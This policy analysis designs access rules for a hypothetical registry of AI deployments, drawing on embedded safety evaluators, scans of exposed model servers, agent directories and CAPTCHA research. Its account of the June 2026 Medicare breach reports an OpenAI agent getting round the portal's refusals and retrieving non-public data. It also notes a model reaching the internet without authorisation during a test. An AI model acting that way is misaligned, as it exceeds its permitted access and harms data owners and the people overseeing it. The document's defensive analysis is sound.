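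More access makes leaks more harmful. An evaluator who learns how to defeat a safety filter could misuse that knowledge or let it leak, and one who works for several companies might reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and connections that keep the model on the company's servers. WHOIS had none of these when anyone could search it anonymously. These protections are practical for a few evaluators whose names the company knows, but much harder to apply to the general public.

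The levels set what evaluators may see but don't cover what they may publish. One of the suggested safeguards, a non-disclosure agreement, could prevent them from telling the public what they found. No level includes a list of the model's customers, so an evaluator with AL3 access to Meridian 3 might never hear of Marrow Bay Water.

### Embedded assessors and their right to publish

In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

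Anthropic cannot veto the findings of the six METR staff, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that judgement.

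METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement reveals almost nothing confidential and helps readers judge how far to trust the public version. A registry could require one from anyone who reviews its restricted records.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Their terms differ:

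- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its conditions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
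- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about any such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

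METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

The restriction on internal models is the most serious of these limits because the 2024 registry would not cover those models either. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in one, the board committee would know about it, but the public might not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but considered Altman's promise unmet. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that OpenAI intends to allow broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but they have not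 settled the details.

The assessors also work only with the companies' permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. These ties do not make METR's findings wrong, and it has published a conclusion about Anthropic's public report that the company is unlikely to have welcomed. But the point about revocation is correct for any voluntary arrangement.

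The registry proposed in 2023 has an advantage over the assessors, whose access is voluntary. The law would require companies to file, and they could not withdraw the government's access after an unwelcome finding. But the registry would be confidential, while the assessors can tell the public at least part of what they learn. A law could give selected outsiders the right to read the restricted filings and publish their conclusions, with a regulator instead of the developer deciding what to redact.

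## What deployment records would give attackers and people harmed

Keeping a record confidential protects an operator only from people who cannot find the same information another way. Some AI systems already expose this information because their servers respond to anyone on the internet who connects to them. Outsiders can find very little about other systems, so an attacker would learn much more from a public record of those.

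### What internet scans already reveal

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted the language-model services that people run on their own or rented servers. They searched FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected devices, for features that identify each of 15 popular programs, such as the title of its start page. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 services.

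That total probably overstates the number of separate AI deployments. About 9% of the services ran Jupyter Notebook or FastAPI, which programmers also use for work unrelated to language models. In one cluster, 6,206 services shared a single domain and two network addresses.

The researchers then tested what a stranger could learn from a sample of the servers. Nearly half of the services ran Ollama, a program for running downloadable models on one's own computer. Of 384 Ollama servers in the sample, 289 (75%) listed their models without requiring a login, and 220 (57%) responded to requests to generate text. If the sample was representative, anyone could get a list of models from about 117,000 Ollama servers. Some other programs exposed much less. Only two of 381 sampled servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface, responded to any of the requests.

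A second scan, by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, followed exposed Ollama servers for 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's report on the scan, counts 175,108 of them in 130 countries. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so each owner had changed a setting, perhaps without realising that this exposed the server. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

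About 48% of the servers advertised that they could call tools, which means the model can use other software for tasks such as running code or fetching a file. SentinelLABS considers this ability, combined with open access and weak login controls, the most severe risk it found. However, advertising the ability does not show that the owner had connected any tools.

Neither scan counted frontier deployments. The most common models in the SentinelLABS data came from downloadable families such as Llama and Qwen2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size threshold in the 2024 registry proposal. If Marrow Bay Water reaches Meridian 3 through Orrin Labs' servers, a scan for self-hosted models would not find that deployment. An attacker would learn little more about an openly reachable server from a public record than from a scan, but the scans are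 no evidence that the same is true of Marrow Bay's deployment.

### Identifying the model behind a service

When a service accepts questions from strangers, they may be able to tell from its answers which model produced them. Researchers call this kind of identification fingerprinting. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box methods, which examine the model's internal data, from black-box methods, which use only questions and answers. Outsiders normally have to use a black-box method to identify the model in a company's product.

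*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several ways to identify the model behind a service. LLMmap sends the service questions, some about facts, some about safety and some in more than one language, and passes the answers to a program trained to tell models apart. Model equality testing sends the same requests to the service and to a known model, then compares the range of responses. It can confirm or reject a guess about which model the service runs, but the tester needs that guess to begin.

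A method that works in development can do much worse on unfamiliar services. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt reveals the service's model family. The method was perfect on the services used to develop it. On services held back for the final test, it could assess only half of the cases, and it recognised only half of the true matches among those. If the cases it could assess included half of all the true matches, it found about a quarter of them overall.

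Token counts are an unusually narrow clue, so this result is weak evidence about LLMmap. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes black-box methods in general as less reliable than white-box methods, because a model's outputs vary. Accuracy also costs money, since the tester pays for each query. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) says that a provider could fake a fingerprint to pass one model off as another.

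A public model field would spare an attacker this work and uncertainty. It would matter most for systems that outsiders cannot query. Marrow Bay's system reads pump sensors and has no public chat window, so an outsider could not run a black-box test on it, and the registry might be the only place to learn the model's name. The system's isolation also protects it to some extent, because an attacker who knows of a flaw in Meridian 3 still needs a way to get input to Marrow Bay's copy.

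### Whether a weakness carries over to other models

The model field's value to an attacker also depends on how many models share a weakness. If a way around one model's safeguards usually works on others, an attacker can try it everywhere and gains little from knowing which model each company uses. But if it works only on Meridian 3, a list of Meridian 3 deployments saves the attacker from trying it on other models.

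Some indirect evidence suggests that closely related models share weaknesses. *One Sequence Is Enough* mentions ProFLingo, which uses specially chosen queries to test whether one model derives from another. This test can work only if a modified model keeps some of its parent's unusual responses, but those responses are not necessarily security weaknesses.

SentinelLABS makes a similar inference about the servers it studied. Nearly half used the same compressed model format, so it argues that a flaw in how these models process text could affect a large share of them at once. This is plausible because shared software has spread flaws in the past, but SentinelLABS did not demonstrate such a flaw.

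If related models share weaknesses, a registry that published the name "Meridian" but hid the version number would protect operators less than it appeared to. The version number would still be sensitive after Orrin Labs repaired a fault, because attackers could use it to identify customers who had not yet moved to the repaired version.

### The fields most useful to an attacker

The table compares what outsiders can often find already with what a public record would add.

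| Field | What outsiders can often find already | What a public record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired faults | Usually nothing | A possible way in, until the operator fixes it |
| Connected tools and permissions | Some exposed servers advertise them | What an attacker could make the system do |
| Exact model version | A guess, if the service answers strangers | A reliable match with known weaknesses |
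| Network address | Scans find exposed servers, often without an owner's name | A link between the server and a named company |
| Hosting site | Often the cloud company, from the address | A building to break into or disrupt |
| Operator's name | The company's existence, but perhaps not its use of AI | The fact that it uses AI |
| Role address for contact | Often on the company's website | Little beyond another target for spam and phishing |
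| Date the system went into use | Sometimes in announcements | Very little |

Unrepaired faults are the clearest case for secrecy. People who rely on a system may need to know that it is unsafe, but a warning need not describe the fault. The case for withholding network addresses is nearly as strong, since someone with a complaint wants a person to answer it and has no use for the server's location.

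Whether to publish a system's connected tools and permissions is harder to decide. They determine how much damage a compromised system could do, so both an attacker and a resident might want to know whether Marrow Bay's AI can operate pumps. If it cannot, a short public statement saying so would answer the resident's question without naming the maintenance software.

The risk of disclosing where a model is hosted depends on who owns the site. McKernon and colleagues list hardware locations as hazardous information, which makes sense for a company with its own server room. But if thousands of customers use Meridian 3 on Orrin Labs' servers, their records would all give the same few buildings, and an attacker would learn no new locations after the first record.

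Companies can use the sensitive fields themselves. Participants in the research for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an internal card for each AI agent, listing its owner, developer, risk assessment, connected tools and degree of autonomy. Security staff would use these details to limit what the agent could do. An intruder could use the same card to plan an attack, so a company should have one but would not want to publish it in full.

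These details would be more dangerous still in a searchable collection, as officials feared with the chemical accident scenarios.

### Directories of AI agents

Some operators already publish these fields so that other software can find and use their agents. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for communication between agents, the provider places a machine-readable file called an Agent Card at a standard web address. The example card in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the agent's name, web address, version, skills and accepted forms of login. A client can fetch cards from a registry and pick the agent whose skills best fit the task, so search by capability is one of the main purposes of such a registry.

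Whoever builds a directory of agents decides whether people can search it by operator. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that the A2A protocol does not define a way to discover agents. A client may get the addresses of agent cards from standard web locations, a curated registry or its own settings. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for registering and finding agents, separates public entry points from those for its own servers and for internal use. This separation controls who may use a function but does not by itself limit how many records a member of the public may copy.

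The agent identifiers in China's national system and in *Law at the Speed of AI* leave a similar gap. Both designs make it harder to search by owner, but hiding owners does not stop someone from enumerating the identifiers.

No known statement from the designers of A2A or OpenAgenet addresses harvesting. *We Have All the Cards* covers a different danger, that a stranger's description on a card could influence which service an agent chooses. When choosing, the agent puts the free text from each card directly into its model's context, the material the model reads before it responds.

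Researchers have already harvested similar directories on a large scale. Many of these directories list servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a team that crawled six marketplaces and found more than half of the listed projects invalid or of little value. Another team studied 67,057 entries from six registries and identified 833 vulnerable servers, or about 1.2% if each entry was a separate server.

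Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and tested live servers. He gathered candidate addresses from 11 sources, including three MCP directories, code-sharing sites and internet scans. Over four rounds in July 2026, he confirmed 640 working servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Nearly 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common login standard, although some may have used another kind of login or been left open on purpose.

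Directories are more useful for finding MCP servers than for finding Ollama servers, because MCP servers have no predictable port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections). Padilla found that no single source covered them adequately, so an attacker would also gain by combining several. The resulting list would soon be inaccurate, since 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round had disappeared about three days later. A registry whose operators reviewed their entries only twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues proposed for models, would be badly out of date for systems like these.

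Nobody appears to have traced an attack to a public AI registry or agent directory. The risk is inferred, mainly from researchers' use of such lists to find vulnerable servers. Criminals could use them the same way.

### Who needs to find an operator

Many people harmed by an AI system already know who operates it. If a bank's fraud desk wrongly freezes an account, the customer knows the bank but may not know that an AI system made the decision or how to challenge it. An exact search for the bank's name would be enough to find out. The customer doesn't need to know the model version or search for every other bank that uses the model.

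Someone whose website or computer an AI agent has disrupted may not be able to identify the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only seven publish both a stable user-agent string, the text with which software identifies itself to a website, and network addresses that a site can check. Six use strings resembling those of the Chrome browser. The index found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI.

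Website owners may eventually be able to recognise an agent's maker from its behaviour, the aim of the tools in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), but the maker is often not the operator. A site owner who worked out that an agent ran on an Orrin Labs product would still have to ask Orrin Labs which customer had sent it. If the agent's requests carried an identifier for the deployment, the site owner could contact the customer directly.

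Researchers who find an exposed server also need to reach its owner. More than 210,000 of the services Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of its results and warned that investigators often cannot identify who is responsible. A registry could store network addresses without displaying them, and give a contact only to someone who entered the server's address.

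An address lookup would need a strict rate limit. At one query a second, a person with SentinelLABS' list could check all 175,108 addresses in about two days and learn which belonged to registered operators. The lookup would also do little for servers in people's homes, whose owners are unlikely to register and may not know that strangers can reach them.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In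 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that the access happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for it.

The timeline comes mainly from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The last date is from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Dates are in Australian time. It was still June 18 in California when the breach happened.

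| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
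| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of it by now | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

The severity of the breach is still unclear. OpenAI's email said that the model had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reported that it had accessed credentials. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's own code had directed visitors to an address with no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. At the time, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. These doubts affect who was at fault, but not when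 each side learned of the incident.

During the first 54 days, a contact lookup could have helped only if someone in Australia had noticed the agent. Staff had an opportunity to notice it, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. If the requests had carried an identifier and staff had examined the refusals, an exact lookup might have led them to a duty officer at OpenAI in June. The registry would also have had to cover agents under test, because one limited to deployments in products and services could have left this agent out.

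A lookup would not have shortened the 29-day delay that followed, because OpenAI already knew whose portal its agent had entered and could have contacted the agency at any time. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A reporting deadline would have helped more than a registry. Under a 72-hour limit like the one New York will impose on developers for safety incidents, the notice would have been due by August 15, 26 days before it was given, if the rule covered this kind of incident.

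Better contact details could have saved time once OpenAI decided to email Services Australia. The email went unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked that inbox only once a day, although the agency had a security operations centre that worked around the clock. OpenAI needed the agency's urgent contact, which a registry of AI operators would not contain. A registry meant to speed up warnings should therefore list urgent contacts for organisations that AI systems might affect, as well as for those that run the systems.

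The remaining delays happened within the government. Services Australia had OpenAI's email and its offer of a briefing by September 11, but took another 11 days to ask the company for details. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that existing procedures suited malicious cyberattacks but were not designed to identify novel incidents like this one.

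The review also judged that OpenAI's initial "timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate". It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but the review itself did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one.

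## A worked access scheme for a registry of frontier deployments

To help Services Australia, a registry would have had to give its staff a contact within minutes, while denying criminals a list of targets. This section uses an invented registry to test whether one set of access rules can do both. The rules are illustrative, and no source recommends them. The registry holds records of 100,000 deployments run by 20,000 organisations, including Marrow Bay Water, and a separate list of 200 frontier models, including Orrin Labs' Meridian 3.

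### Eleven fields

| Field | Use in holding someone to account | Abuse | Available elsewhere? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's name | Tells people whom to complain to or sue | Reveals that the organisation uses AI | Sometimes, in announcements | Everyone |
| Provider's name | Identifies who built the system | Gives hackers a supplier to attack | Often, in marketing | Everyone |
| Sector | Allows comparison of hospitals or banks | Narrows a search for targets | Yes, from the operator's business | Everyone |
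| Purpose | Shows whether AI played a part in a decision | Picks out valuable systems | Sometimes | Everyone, in one general sentence |
| Responsible contact | Gets a complaint or warning to someone | Spam and phishing | Often only a general address | Everyone, as a role address |
| Permissions | Shows whether the system can act without a person | Shows what a hijacked system could do | Rarely | Everyone, in one sentence; details for regulators |
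| Test summary | Shows whether anyone checked the system | Hints at weak points | The developer's tests, seldom the operator's | Affected parties |
| Incident history | Shows whether the system has caused harm before | Shows which systems have failed | Only in news reports | Affected parties; everyone after a delay |
| Model and version | Shows whether a known fault applies | Matches the system to known weaknesses | Sometimes, by questioning the system | Vetted users |
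| Hosting site | Shows which country's law applies | Gives saboteurs a building | Often only the cloud company | Regulators |
| Unrepaired faults | Shows whether the operator ignored a danger | Offers a way in | Rarely | Regulators |

Vetted users, who are researchers and journalists approved by the registry, also see everything that affected parties see. An affected party is someone with a bill, a decision letter or a server log that connects them to the operator. Marrow Bay has thousands of customers, any of whom could pass on what they read, so the registry has to show affected parties only fields that would do limited harm if leaked.

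When the registry hides the model, a patient who reads about a fault in Meridian 3 cannot check whether their hospital uses it. The registry could partly address this by requiring operators to tell affected parties when a serious known fault applies to them.

### Five queries and four groups of users

| Query | Public | Affected parties | Vetted users | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named deployment | Public fields | Adds tests and incidents | Adds model and version | Full record |
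| All deployments by one company | Public fields, for ten companies a month | Adds tests and incidents for their own operator | Full list, without hosting sites or faults | Full list |
| All uses of Meridian 3 in hospitals | Total only | Total only | Full list, without hosting sites or faults | Full list |
| All entries with an incident | Totals, then a delayed list | The same, plus their own operator's incidents at once | Full list, without hosting sites or faults | Full list |
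| The whole file | No | No | On the registry's own computers, without hosting sites or faults | Yes, with a log of each copy |

Suppose someone publishes a way around Meridian 3's safeguards, and 120 hospitals use the model. A regulator can list all 120 and warn them that day. A journalist with vetted access can check the following week whether the regulator reached them all. A criminal without a vetted login can see how many hospitals use the model but not which ones.

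Vetted users may name operators in what they publish but may not republish whole lists. The chemical accident rules barred researchers from passing on any of the data, and a journalist could do little under such a rule.

### Copying the registry one record at a time

The table applies the copying formula from the Verio case, with a limit of 250 exact lookups a day for each network address.

| Target | One address | 400 addresses |
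|---|---|---|
| 200 models, known by name | Under a day | Under a day |
| 100,000 deployments, numbered in sequence | 400 days | 1 day |
| 20,000 deployments whose identifiers appear online | 80 days | Under a day |
| 100,000 deployments with random 12-character identifiers | About 126 million years to find one | About 316,000 years to find one |

The lookup limit does not protect the model list. Even at ten lookups a day, someone could copy the whole list in 20 days, so anything sensitive about a model has to stay out of the public fields.

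The last row assumes that each character is one of 32 symbols, which gives about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible identifiers. One guess in 11.5 trillion would find a record. Shorter random identifiers would give much less protection. For example, one guess in 1,000 would succeed with eight random digits.

The best recent evidence comes from WhatsApp, whose servers let users check whether a phone number has an account. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) generated 63 billion plausible numbers and found 3.5 billion accounts. They used one university server and checked about 7,000 numbers a second in each session. WhatsApp did not stop them, though they did not try to hide. At that speed, someone could try every eight-digit identifier in four hours, but would need about 52 years to find a single 12-character one.

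Austria's phone numbers show why identifiers also need to be random. The country has over 500 billion possible mobile numbers for about nine million people, and checking them all would have taken the researchers nearly a year. But phone companies issue numbers in blocks, so the researchers could cut the list to 480 million.

Keeping identifiers secret would reduce accountability, though, because people can look up a deployment only if they have seen its identifier. Anyone could collect the identifiers that operators display, so the table includes a row for 20,000 identifiers found online.

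Company names are easier still to collect. If only 150 of the 20,000 operators are water companies, one person searching ten companies a month could cover them all in 15 months, and 15 people could do it in one month, even though one person would need about 167 years to search every operator. The registry should therefore judge a limit by the smallest list that would be useful to an attacker. The public fields for water companies must be safe even if everyone has all of them, so Marrow Bay's public purpose should read "helps schedule maintenance" and leave out the pump sensors.

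WhatsApp's remedy was to limit how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. Repeated checks on the same contacts do not count toward the limit. The researchers retested the service and confirmed that the new measures worked by early October 2025, 13 months after they first reported weak limits. If the invented registry let each account look up 100 different deployments, someone would need 1,000 accounts to copy the whole registry. A consumer lawyer who needed more than 100 could apply for vetted access.

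### Puzzle tests and rate limits against AI agents

All these limits depend on the registry being able to tell users apart. Network addresses no longer distinguish users well, because people can rent household internet connections to disguise where their queries come from. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Spur, a company that tracks these rental services, had seen 250 million of their addresses in 90 days. Two of the largest providers disputed Spur's figures for their own networks, but copying 100,000 records in a day would take only 400 addresses. In January 2026, Google disrupted one such network, which spanned millions of devices, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026).

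Many websites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI agent it tested did far worse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages.

Song and colleagues then checked how the models reached their answers, for example whether they had dragged a slider along a plausible path. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. Checking the process was a much better defence than checking the answer, at least against models from early 2026.

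Reports about newer models conflict. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 got onto the internet without authorisation during a test and tried to open an account on a software site, but could not solve a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) mentions both this failure and unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game built from such puzzles. A registry should not rely on CAPTCHAs to keep AI agents out, because the next model may be able to solve them.

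An attacker doesn't need a capable model to get past puzzle tests. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that paid solving services defeated almost all the puzzle tests they supported, for $0.10 to $5 per 1,000. At those prices, solving one puzzle for each of 100,000 records would cost $10 to $500. Defences that score the whole browsing session held up much better against the services, but AI agents could still pass them under some conditions.

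Browser checks can still be worth having. *Battlebots for Repositories* (TDL, 2026) reports that staff at a library network found that their repository software's rate limits did not stop AI crawlers but that browser checks were working. The SANS Internet Storm Center added a similar check to stop bulk downloads of its data on internet addresses and judged that it worked well enough. Such checks may work less well against a gang that wants a list of water companies, because it has no easier site to move on to, as a crawler looking for any text would.

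Blocking all automated users would also block honest ones, such as a patient's AI assistant looking up a hospital. Library repositories have the same problem because, as UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* points out, readers find most of their contents through search engines and other automated services. A per-address limit would also treat thousands of people using one company's assistants as a single user, as happened to Google's WHOIS lookups in 2004.

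Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a way to limit each person without identifying them:

1. The user gets a digital credential that holds a number of permitted queries.
2. With each query, the user's software proves that the credential is valid and has queries left, without revealing who holds it.
3. The website answers and replaces the credential with one that has one query fewer.
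4. The website refuses any credential that someone has already used, so copying one gains nothing.

This works only if people cannot easily get more credentials. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* makes the same point about rate limits in general, which fail if attackers can easily create new identities to reset their allowance. In June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were developing a shared system in which trusted sites would vouch for visitors without identifying them. They had not decided what a site must know about someone before vouching for them, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026).

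Anonymous credentials would suit exact lookups in the hypothetical registry, because a person checking on their own bank should not have to give their name. They suit company searches less well, because the registry's operator could not link one person's queries and so would not notice that somebody had searched only for water companies. Company searches should therefore require a named account.

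### When limiting queries protects anything

Limiting queries will not protect Marrow Bay from someone who has already decided to attack it, because that person needs only one lookup. The registry can protect the company from such an attacker only by leaving a field out of the answer.

Limits help against someone who would attack any vulnerable operator and doesn't yet know which ones exist. They work only if the attacker can't get a list of names or identifiers elsewhere, the useful part of the registry is too large to copy within the limit, and new accounts are hard to get. Lists of hospitals and water companies are easy to find, so the public fields for those sectors have to be safe without any limit. Limits might protect the whole record of an obscure software firm that never displays its random identifier.

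Blocking searches by model while showing the model in each record would be the weakest combination, because an attacker could copy the records and search the copy by model.

### Finding patterns across companies

Suppose that nine of the 120 hospitals using Meridian 3 (7.5%) have reported a medication error, compared with seven of the 280 using other models (2.5%). Each hospital knows only about its own error, and may blame a nurse or a badly written prescription. To notice the difference, somebody has to list all the incidents and count the hospitals using each model.

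An investigator could list every hospital using Meridian 3 with a reverse lookup on the model, and every hospital incident with a keyword search. WHOIS withdrew both kinds of search. An investigator with only exact lookup would need the identifiers of all 400 deployments and permission to see the model field in each. The threefold difference would still be only a lead, because comparing enough models will turn up some large differences by chance.

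**Published totals** could reveal this pattern to everyone without naming a hospital, provided the registry counted incidents by both model and sector. They would not show whether the nine hospitals had the same version or bought it from the same supplier. Small totals can also identify an operator. If a county has one hospital and the table shows one Meridian 3 deployment there, readers can tell that the hospital uses the model. The registry could hide totals below five and publish only every three months, so readers could not connect a rise from 120 to 121 with one hospital's announcement that week.

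**Delayed release** suits incidents that stop being dangerous once the fault is repaired. The invented registry publishes each incident 90 days after the operator repairs the fault, or after a year if the operator hasn't repaired it by then. The one-year limit stops slow operators from keeping an incident secret. Entries for unrepaired faults leave out how the fault works, so attackers don't get instructions. The delay makes the list useless as a warning. It also does little to protect fields that seldom change, such as a hosting site. For example, Gegenhuber and colleagues found that nearly half of the phone numbers in a Facebook leak published in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp years later.

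Role-based contact addresses protect employees from spam with almost no loss to the public, but they don't help reveal patterns. The registry should also test them. It could message each contact every three months and mark the record if nobody replies within a day. This check would have exposed an inbox as slow as the one that received OpenAI's warning.

**Logged searches** come closest to replacing open search because they let vetted users ask questions nobody planned for. A named researcher who leaks a list risks being caught through the log, but only after the damage is done, and someone using a stolen login may not care. The logs are also sensitive, since they would show a company or a regulator which journalist was investigating it. An independent auditor should hold them, and operators and regulators should need a court order to read them.

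The public could use the totals to notice a problem, and vetted users could then use logged searches to find its cause. This fails if the registry refuses to vet people who apply for access.

### Vetting, refusals and review dates

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, is a recent test of vetted access. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to national regulators for platforms' internal data. They had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but nobody had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). A European Commission official said the process was improving. To help others, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published the lessons of their own rejected request in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

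Separate rules give researchers access to data already public on the platforms. The Commission found that X had obstructed this access with restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The decision bars platforms from refusing researchers because of their affiliation or location.

The invented registry tries to avoid these failures with five controls.

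**Criteria.** Applicants must show who they are, that their work serves a public purpose, and that they can keep data secure. Their employer and nationality don't count, so freelance journalists can qualify. The registry approves a person for a year instead of judging each query, which avoids the case-by-case reviews that slowed requests for WHOIS data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough. The registry could ask the same, but applicants can't judge this without knowing what the restricted file contains. The registry should therefore publish the full list of fields and a sample file of invented records. The European Commission similarly requires regulators and platforms to publish information that helps researchers apply.

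**Deadlines.** The registry has 15 working days to decide on an application for vetted access and 72 hours to answer an affected party. If it misses a deadline, the case goes straight to appeal. Late applications are not approved automatically, although that would be simpler, because criminals could then flood the registry with applications and wait for the deadlines to pass.

**Appeals.** A body outside the registry hears appeals free of charge and can read the restricted record. The registry must give a specific reason for each refusal, because an applicant can't correct or contest a vague reason such as "security concerns".

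**Audit of refusals.** Staff who expect blame for a leak but not for a wrongful refusal will tend to refuse, and most people who are refused will not appeal. Each year, an independent reviewer therefore checks 100 randomly chosen refusals and publishes the share that were wrong. If the reviewer found 12 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 20%. The reviewer should also check 100 approvals.

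**Review dates.** Every restriction has a published reason and expires after two years unless the registry renews it with evidence, such as phishing sent to decoy records or attacks traced to a registry search. If a restriction expires because nobody reviewed it, only vetted users gain access to the field, because a public release cannot be undone. The exception is unrepaired faults, which only regulators can see until the operator repairs them. Before opening any other field to everyone, the registry would release it for one low-risk sector and watch for abuse for six months.
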